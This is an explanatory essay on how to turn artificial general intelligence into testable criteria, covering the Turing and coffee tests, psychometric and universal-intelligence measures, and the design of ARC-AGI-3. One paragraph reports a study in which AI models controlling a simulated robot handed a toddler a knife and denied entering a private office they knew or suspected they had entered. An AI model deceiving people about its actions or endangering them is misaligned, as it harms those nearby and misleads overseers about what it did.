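# Operationalising artificial general intelligence: how to test for transfer, causal reasoning and stable autonomous goals

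## What it means to turn general intelligence into a test

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Definitions differ in the details, but all of them contrast AGI with a program that does only one thing, such as playing chess. Researchers can't observe that breadth directly, so they infer it from what a system does, such as the answers it gives, the moves it makes in a game, or whether the code it writes runs. Operationalising general intelligence means specifying beforehand which observations would count as evidence of it.

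People make large claims about AGI without specifying how to test them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Critics therefore had no definite claim to dispute.

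### The vocabulary of testing

An *operational definition* of a property specifies a procedure and the result that counts as having the property. For example, a mineral can be defined as harder than glass if it scratches glass. This definition covers less than the everyday word "hard", but two people who apply it will get the same answer.

A test's *construct* is the unobservable property it aims to measure. Reading ability is a construct, and the number of correct answers about a passage is a measurement of it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. If every passage in a reading exam is about cricket, the exam partly measures knowledge of cricket. With AI systems, the other influence on the score is often earlier exposure to the questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google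 DeepMind, warns that a system's score reveals little about general intelligence if the system has already seen the solutions. It therefore calls for *held-out* tasks, which testers keep from developers and out of training data until they run the test.

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Many benchmarks consist only of questions and answers, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key. Others need an *agent*, a system that chooses actions over many steps, and an *environment*, the surroundings in which those actions have effects. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and the flat it cleans is its environment. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, distinguishes the environment from the task, which supplies the criteria for success, so the same kitchen can be the environment for both making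 coffee and washing up.

People confuse the model with the harness. The *model* is the trained network that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. When a language model plays a video game, the harness passes it the screen and turns its reply "left" into a key press. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues still favour testing the whole system, though they concede that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

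### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about what would happen if rival states could automate their weapons production. Late in the paper, he defines it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more concerned with minds than it was. Gubrud was concerned with who would run mines and plan battles, and he wrote that such systems need not be conscious.

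The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's use of it. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives by email, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so" and says he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards. He also criticises the name he popularised, arguing that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Both faults create practical problems for a test designer, who has to decide how much generality is enough and how to measure it.

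### Four early tests, and how to pass them without generality

Early proposals mostly relied on a single demanding task, on the reasoning that only a general intelligence could do it. Chess is a reason to be wary of this approach. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, though they added that there might be a trick to chess that stood to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) note in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not apply its skill to any other domain unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

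The best-known proposal is the Turing test, from Alan Turing's 1950 paper. A human judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. A pass should show very wide competence because the judge may raise any subject, but what it shows in practice depends on the subjects judges choose. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 five-minute games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a laconic, slang-using 19-year-old, and 36% of the time without that persona. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, about the same share as the far more capable GPT-4o.

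So a machine can do well on the test largely through tone. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain the result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual human. That is a fair answer to the charge that the judges were merely gullible, but it does not make the result a measure of intelligence, and they themselves call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable grounds for a correct verdict, so a machine with broad knowledge would do better by hiding it.

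The coffee test uses a physical task instead of conversation. It is based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with its builders, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not accept physical help. A pass would show that perception, language, planning and object handling work together in a place that nobody prepared. Adams and colleagues thought the test extremely hard to cheat, because the only practical way to pass would be to build general learning skills that would also work for any similar chore.

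That economic argument looks weaker now. Memo, a wheeled robot from the startup Sunday Robotics, learns from recordings of people doing housework in sensor-equipped gloves. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes watching it make an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View. By July 2026, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), Memo could fold laundry almost without fail in homes it had never entered, but its coffee-making was still unreliable. Another company, Figure, had a humanoid make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that pretraining on data of human behaviour raised success on whole tasks to 56%, against 9% for a comparable model without it. Evidently a robot can learn to do one chore reliably in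 unfamiliar homes without doing others as well, and the same could well happen with making coffee. There is also a more general route. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid around an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen, choosing among five ready-made skills such as grasping and opening drawers. A robot could pass the coffee test by either route, and the result would not show which one it had used.

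Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, in which a machine enrols at a human university, takes classes in the same way as the other students and earns its degree. This would show that it can learn several subjects over years and cope with teachers and deadlines. But a language model already trained on the textbooks and many past exam papers could graduate having learned nothing at university. Testing the machine on its first day as well as its last would reveal this, and so would courses whose content is newer than the model.

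In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested the employment test, which programs pass if they could fully automate economically important jobs. MIRI, which preferred this test to the other three, imagined a list of such jobs with a vocational exam for each, and admitted that probably no single person could pass them all. Success would show economically important breadth, but a developer could write a separate specialised program for every job and add a front end that picks the right one. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement", after the programming construct that selects one of many branches, and see it as the obvious risk of any long task list. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but his pass condition doesn't test whether a system can be taught.

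### Why transfer, causal reasoning and stable goals recur as targets

These loopholes all exist because the test measures only what a system can do on the day, and not how it gained that ability. The usual remedy is to test for *transfer*, the effect that experience with one task has on learning or performing a different one. MIRI illustrates the need for this with an imaginary "Kludge AI", which combines the best narrow programs of its day and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. Adding programs would let it succeed at more tasks, but wouldn't make any of the programs useful for a task outside that set.

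Bieger and colleagues write performance as *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*), where *X* is the task, *A* is the system with its constant features, and *K* is the knowledge it holds at that moment. An ordinary benchmark gives a single value of *P*, which may be high because the developers supplied a large *K* or because *A* acquires knowledge quickly. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to let the system gain experience and then measure how much that experience helps on another task.

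Causal reasoning matters once conditions change. Adams and colleagues include a kitchen with incomplete equipment among their sample tasks for the coffee test. A drip pot works without its lid, but a percolator does not, because boiling water spurts up inside it. A robot that has only seen complete pots has no data on missing lids, but it can work out which pot to use if it knows what the lid does. Adams and colleagues also note that a robot might learn the same rule by induction from many kitchens, so choosing the right pot does not by itself prove that the robot understands why it works. This ambiguity accounts for much of the difficulty of testing causal reasoning.

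Stable goals belong in the test because a general system is supposed to work for long stretches without supervision. A person can correct a misunderstanding at once in a five-minute conversation, but over a thousand steps nobody may be watching, and a small shift in what the agent is pursuing affects everything it does afterwards. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited already listed "autonomous self-control" among the marks of AGI. Bieger and colleagues want evidence that a general system will adapt its behaviour in new situations but keep its core values unchanged. This is difficult because the same capacity for change that makes transfer possible could also change the goals.

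### Ability and propensity

Transfer and causal reasoning are *abilities*, or things a system can do. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as taking risks or admitting mistakes. A few clean successes on a hard task are strong evidence of an ability, since luck rarely explains them, but a failure may only mean that the instructions were poor. For a propensity, the tester needs to measure how often the system behaves that way in situations like those it will encounter.

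Goal stability depends on both ability and propensity. Suppose an agent is told to keep a project under budget, and at step 400 it overspends. It may have lost track of the limit, which is a failure of memory and so of ability. Or it may still have the limit on record and overspend anyway, which is a matter of propensity. The overspending looks the same in both cases, but a larger memory would fix only the first. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their ten cognitive faculties and treat them as a separate evaluation, so a critic could say that goal stability is not part of intelligence. That objection is strong against a claim about intelligence alone, but much weaker against a claim that a system can do a person's job unsupervised. A test designer needs to decide which of these claims to test.

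A recent experiment shows both sorts of failure. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers found that the models often misunderstood their surroundings, which may well explain the knife but less easily explains the denials. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use.

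### What an interactive environment adds

The gap between writing and acting in that experiment is one reason to prefer an *interactive environment*, a test in which the system's actions determine what it observes next. A written question normally contains everything relevant and leaves out most of what is irrelevant, whereas in an interactive environment the system has to find out what matters. Adams and colleagues proposed such a test using video games unknown to the system's developers. The system gets the picture, the sound and a controller, but no access to the game's code, and has to work out the game by pressing buttons and watching the results.

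An interactive test also records how a system reached its answer. Bieger and colleagues compare a multiple-choice exam, where the examiner sees only the completed form, with close observation of behaviour, which takes more work but discards less information. The record can be as simple as a count of actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that a score for completion alone would hide how much experience the model needed before it succeeded. An agent can also change one thing in its environment and see what follows, which gives a tester direct evidence about causal reasoning. A test needs many steps to show whether the agent's goal drifts over time.

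Interaction alone guarantees none of this. The Turing test is interactive, and its judges may try whatever they like. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

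## Choosing a criterion for general intelligence

Two people can agree on everything a system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different criteria. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several kinds of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns. It could not be judged under the economic definition, for lack of data on machines replacing workers. This is one author's scoring, and the evidence predates GPT-6 Astra, but the definitions will still measure different things as models improve. A test designer therefore has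 to choose a criterion before choosing any tasks.

### Outperforming workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company has since published principles that give AGI less weight. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter's definition into two requirements: the system must be capable across different kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every action.

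To apply the definition, an evaluator would compare the system with people who do each job for a living and then combine the results, but the charter contains no rule for combining them. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of 100 occupations, and those 60 account for 40% of all wages. The system outperforms people at most work if the evaluator counts occupations, but not if the evaluator weights them by wages. It's also unclear whether a system outperforms a person if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much.

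OpenAI does have a test that comes fairly close: GDPval, published in September 2025, which consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score. They included scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Even a high GDPval score would only measure performance on single tasks, whereas a job consists of months of them.

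Profit would be easier to measure. Tech Trenches recounts reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least 100 billion dollars in profit. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

### Matching people, ability by ability

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory. Hendrycks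 and colleagues dropped the physical and sensory ones, such as touch and smell, to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors. That left ten domains, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
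| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
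| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage within 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

On the project's page, Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models, so the 57% describes a model from 2025 and is no guide to GPT-6 Astra. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so developers have no answer key to train on. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks, but two graders may well arrive at different totals. Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier proposals, including this one, lack a robust comparison with human performance.

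Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, compares systems with *skilled* adults. Across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th, and a superhuman one beats everybody. Todd defends this comparison in *Do we already have AGI?* on the grounds that employers hire specialists, not random members of the public. Comparing systems with skilled people makes some tests much harder to pass. Most adults cannot translate from Finnish at all, so almost any translation program beats the median adult, but beating the median professional translator is hard. According to Todd, the 2025 update still put the best systems at "emerging", one level below competent. The evaluator has to decide which tasks to include in the range.

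DeepMind's newer framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, fills that gap with ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing one's limits and noticing one's errors) and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these eight. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

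In the first of the protocol's three stages, the evaluator gives the system a broad suite of held-out tasks, each aimed at one ability. The tasks vary in difficulty and also in format, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can inflate a score. An independent party audits the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want the full range of human ability, but argue that real situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and adult life. This baseline is much less demanding than the one in *Levels of AGI*, which uses skilled adults.

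In the third stage, the evaluator calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile, such as 95% on reasoning and 40% on attention. Each figure needs a margin of error because a task may measure the wrong thing and a model may give different answers to the same question.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with imaginary systems and do not profile a real one. They admit that good benchmarks are scarce for four of the ten faculties (attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition). They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, so a model could gain points for general intelligence in their scheme by running on faster chips.

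### Turning a profile into a verdict

A criterion for AGI has to turn a profile of ten numbers into a yes or a no. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of people in perception, 88% in generation, 66% in attention, 45% in learning, 92% in memory, 95% in reasoning, 58% in metacognition, 71% in executive functions, 93% in problem solving and 82% in social cognition.

- The mean is 75, so the system looks comfortably better than most people.
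- The minimum is 45, so it looks like a slightly below-average person, held back by learning.
- Under the rule "above the human median in all ten", it fails.

The last two verdicts both depend on the learning score of 45. The minimum shows how close the system came to passing, whereas under the all-ten rule a 45 counts the same as a 2. If learning rises to 51, the mean rises only slightly, to 75.6, but the third verdict changes to a pass. Other rules are looser. The AGI Society mentions a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. If eight faculties out of ten were enough, this system would pass.

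Being above the human median on all ten faculties is a strict test of human-level intelligence, and most people would probably fail it. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The true share is larger because people who do well at one thing tend to do well at others, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, but it cannot exceed half and is probably far below it. Measurement error makes a pass rarer still. If a system is truly above the median on every faculty, but each measurement has a 10% chance of placing it below, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power, assuming the errors are independent).

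Fourati objects to the mean because strengths can hide a total failure, and proposes a family of averages with an adjustable strictness *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* tends to −∞. Fourati's measure averages $M_p$ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. A stricter mean makes little difference to the imaginary system above, whose geometric mean is 73 and harmonic mean 71. Real models lose much more under Fourati's measure, with GPT-4 falling from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% (Fourati's figure for the 57% above) to 24%.

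Much of that fall comes from how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one-millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. With a floor of 1% it would be about 39%, although no memory test could distinguish the two floors. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average of abilities are different quantities.

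The complaint about hidden failures also applies more to how people read partial scores than to the definition itself. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. But a score of 57% can easily be read as "more than halfway there". They warn that a system could score 90% and have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

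Critics can also fairly call the weights arbitrary. Equal weights favour breadth, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other choices would be reasonable. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 51%. If mathematics counted double, it would rise to 62%. A profile avoids weighting faculties against each other, but the evaluator still needs a rule for combining the tasks within each one. The practical answer is to publish the rule before the test and then check whether the verdict holds under a few other reasonable rules.

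### A measure without people

Another objection is that these criteria are too human-centred. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A comparison with people gives no credit for such abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. That is a good reason to start with people when testing a claim of human-level breadth, but it doesn't help us assess a machine whose intelligence is broad and very unlike ours.

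Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without the human yardstick in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The universal intelligence of an agent is

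$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
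- $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The measure adds up the agent's performance across all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about 0.001, and one of 20 bits has 1,024 times less. Equal weights would not work because the set of environments is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. This is considered the intelligent answer, even though the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

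No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ in general. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, an evaluator would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, others never stop, and no general method can tell them apart. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. The choice of weights is arbitrary in this measure too, though less visibly, because the weights depend on the programming language that the evaluator uses to measure length. If a change of language makes one environment's shortest program 10 bits longer, that environment loses 99.9% of its weight.

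*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accordingly calls it a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers have suggested computable substitutes. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) proposes Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. The AGI Society also lists a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of very different speeds. All of these keep the central idea of sampling many environments that nobody chose with a particular agent in mind.

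### Counting what a system started with

Universal intelligence, like the human comparisons, scores what the agent achieves and not how. Burnell and colleagues chose this approach to test any kind of system without favouring one design. The objection is that systems with very different mechanisms can get identical scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot store memories and compensates by rereading a huge record of the conversation at every step. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that last for weeks. Held-out tasks rule out memorised solutions, but they don't show how much knowledge and practice the system needed.

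François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) centres on a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, with skill itself only the product. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one that plays better at the end is the more intelligent. In the formal version, a system practises a task and produces a *skill program*, a frozen copy of what it has learned. The evaluator then runs this program alone on new situations from the same task.

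*Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the new situations differ from the practice ones:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Sol is the shortest program that handles the new situations well enough, and TrainSol is the shortest one that handles the practice situations perfectly. $H$ is the length of the shortest description, the same quantity as $K$ above, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose Sol for a game's hidden levels takes 1,000 bits. TrainSol lacks a rule for ice, which appears only in the hidden levels, and adding the rule takes 300 bits. The difficulty is then 300/1,000, or 0.3. If TrainSol already handled the hidden levels, the difficulty would be 0, and success on them would show no generalisation.

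The other two terms cover what the system received. *Priors*, *P*, are the share of the solution already present in the system before it starts. *Experience*, *E*, is the share it picks up from practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) sums up the measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it took. Without the averaging over tasks and possible training sequences, the core is

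$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

Two systems can learn to play the game with ice equally well and still score differently. If the difficulty is 0.3 for both, a system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 has a ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience of 1. A system that started with half the solution (priors of 0.5) and needed 0.4 of experience has a ratio of 0.33. The evaluator decides which skills matter by setting the "value of the task", and so chooses how human-centred the measure is. Chollet suggests valuing human-relevant tasks when the aim is to measure human-like intelligence.

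$H$ is uncomputable, so evaluators have to approximate this measure too, and hardly anyone outside a company knows what went into training its commercial models. Chollet's ARC benchmarks approximate the measure with puzzles that need little prior knowledge and that the system has not practised. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive and also compares how many actions the system takes with how many people take. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

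### Where transfer, causal reasoning and goals appear

A designer who wants to test these three properties will find them unevenly spread over the six proposals.

| Proposal | Transfer between tasks | Causal reasoning | Goal persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic definition | Absent | Absent | Implied by "highly autonomous" |
| *Levels of AGI* | Learning new skills counts as a task; carry-over between tasks is absent | Absent | Absent |
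| Ten psychometric domains | Absent; the nearest item is inferring a sorting rule from feedback (1 point) | No separate item; some commonsense questions need it | Absent; the nearest item is applying a user's preferences over time |
| Ten cognitive faculties | No separate entry; the nearest are concept formation and analogical reasoning | Two entries: causal knowledge and causal problem solving | One entry: goal setting and maintenance |
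| Universal intelligence | Absent; each environment counts separately | Implied, since the agent has to learn what its actions do | Fixed by assumption: the agent maximises reward |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Required within a task; set aside between tasks | Absent | Assumed, not measured |

The last row may be surprising, since people often cite Chollet in favour of testing transfer. To keep the mathematics simple, *On the Measure of Intelligence* assumes that the system starts every new task with only its built-in priors, though Chollet adds that the definitions extend readily to a system that keeps learning across tasks. A benchmark that follows the simple version measures adaptation to new situations, but not whether learning one game helped with the next.

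Of the six, the framework of Burnell and colleagues is probably the best starting point for such a designer, because it has a proper human baseline and already names two of the three properties. To add transfer, the designer can follow Chollet and record what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. On goals, *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes a definition by Roli and colleagues that requires a truly general AI to be able to identify and refine its own goals without human help. A designer who accepts that definition cannot count every change of goal as a failure, and has to specify before testing which changes the agent may make.

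## Building an interactive environment and scoring it against people

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to put his definition of intelligence into practice. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the process in enough detail for others to copy or criticise it.

### What the agent sees and does

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action at a time. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, undoing the last move and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The agent is told which kinds of action are available but, according to ARC Prize's developer documentation, not which cells respond to a click, so it may have to try up to 4,096 cells. It can restart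 a level at any time, though *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action and never returns the agent to an earlier level.

The standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't include the rules or describe what winning involves. In a maze game, a player might have to find out which shape it controls, which shapes are dangerous and what ends the level. ARC Prize calls this ability "goal-setting". "Goal inference" would be more accurate, since the prompt supplies the aim of winning and the agent only has to work out what that means. The benchmark therefore gives little information about which goals an agent would choose for itself.

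The designers limited the knowledge a game may require to what psychologists call *core knowledge*. This covers persistent objects that can collide, simple geometry such as inside and outside, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act on purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Their public names are four-character codes, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could be a hint. These restrictions make a language model's store of facts much less useful, but someone who has played many video games will probably still find the controls sooner.

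Each game has several mechanics and at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 levels in total (*Schema*, 2026). The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. For example, one level might teach that a switch opens a door, another that the player can push blocks, and a third might require pushing a block onto a switch. The designers avoided games that repeat a single mechanic on ever larger grids, because solving a larger maze takes more steps but no new ideas.

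### Checking for novelty and luck

The designers judged whether two games were different enough by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them. Two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. For example, two games that each take 200 lines of code to solve, or 400 in total, would fail this test if a single 200-line program solved both.

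This rule is lenient. Two games that share half their mechanics might need a joint program of 300 lines, which is only 25% shorter, so they would pass. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so with the shortest possible programs, only near-copies would fail. The rule can exclude a game with new colours and old logic, but it does not guarantee that an agent finds the second game as unfamiliar as the first.

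The designers also checked that levels were unlikely to be won by luck. They required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten by automated players taking up to a million random steps. They also used software to map a game as a graph of its states and the actions that connect them. This let them calculate, or at least bound, the probability that random play wins a level, which they capped at 1 in 10,000. Tutorial levels are evidently exempt, since random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

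### Testing each game on people

The foundation then tried the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They got no instructions and one attempt at each game. After 20 minutes they were prompted to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. At least ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if two or more of them independently completed every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

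The two-person rule shows that a game is solvable, but not that most people can solve it. If only one person in ten could solve a game, a group of ten testers would still have a 26% chance of including two or more solvers. With 414 candidates, some games that most people can't solve probably passed.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 12 solved sp80. These results add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games are harder, so the share there may well be lower. Players who fail can still make a lot of progress. Only two of 14 players solved bp35, but nine of the 14 completed at least seven of its nine levels.

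ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments is therefore about the group, not the average person. The previous benchmark had the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks in that benchmark's semi-private set, although people had collectively solved every task.

The sample has other weaknesses. Participants were paid volunteers in one city, whereas Burnell and colleagues call for a demographically representative sample. ARC Prize also excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, and counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. Both are reasonable ways to remove careless play, but they probably raise the human results somewhat.

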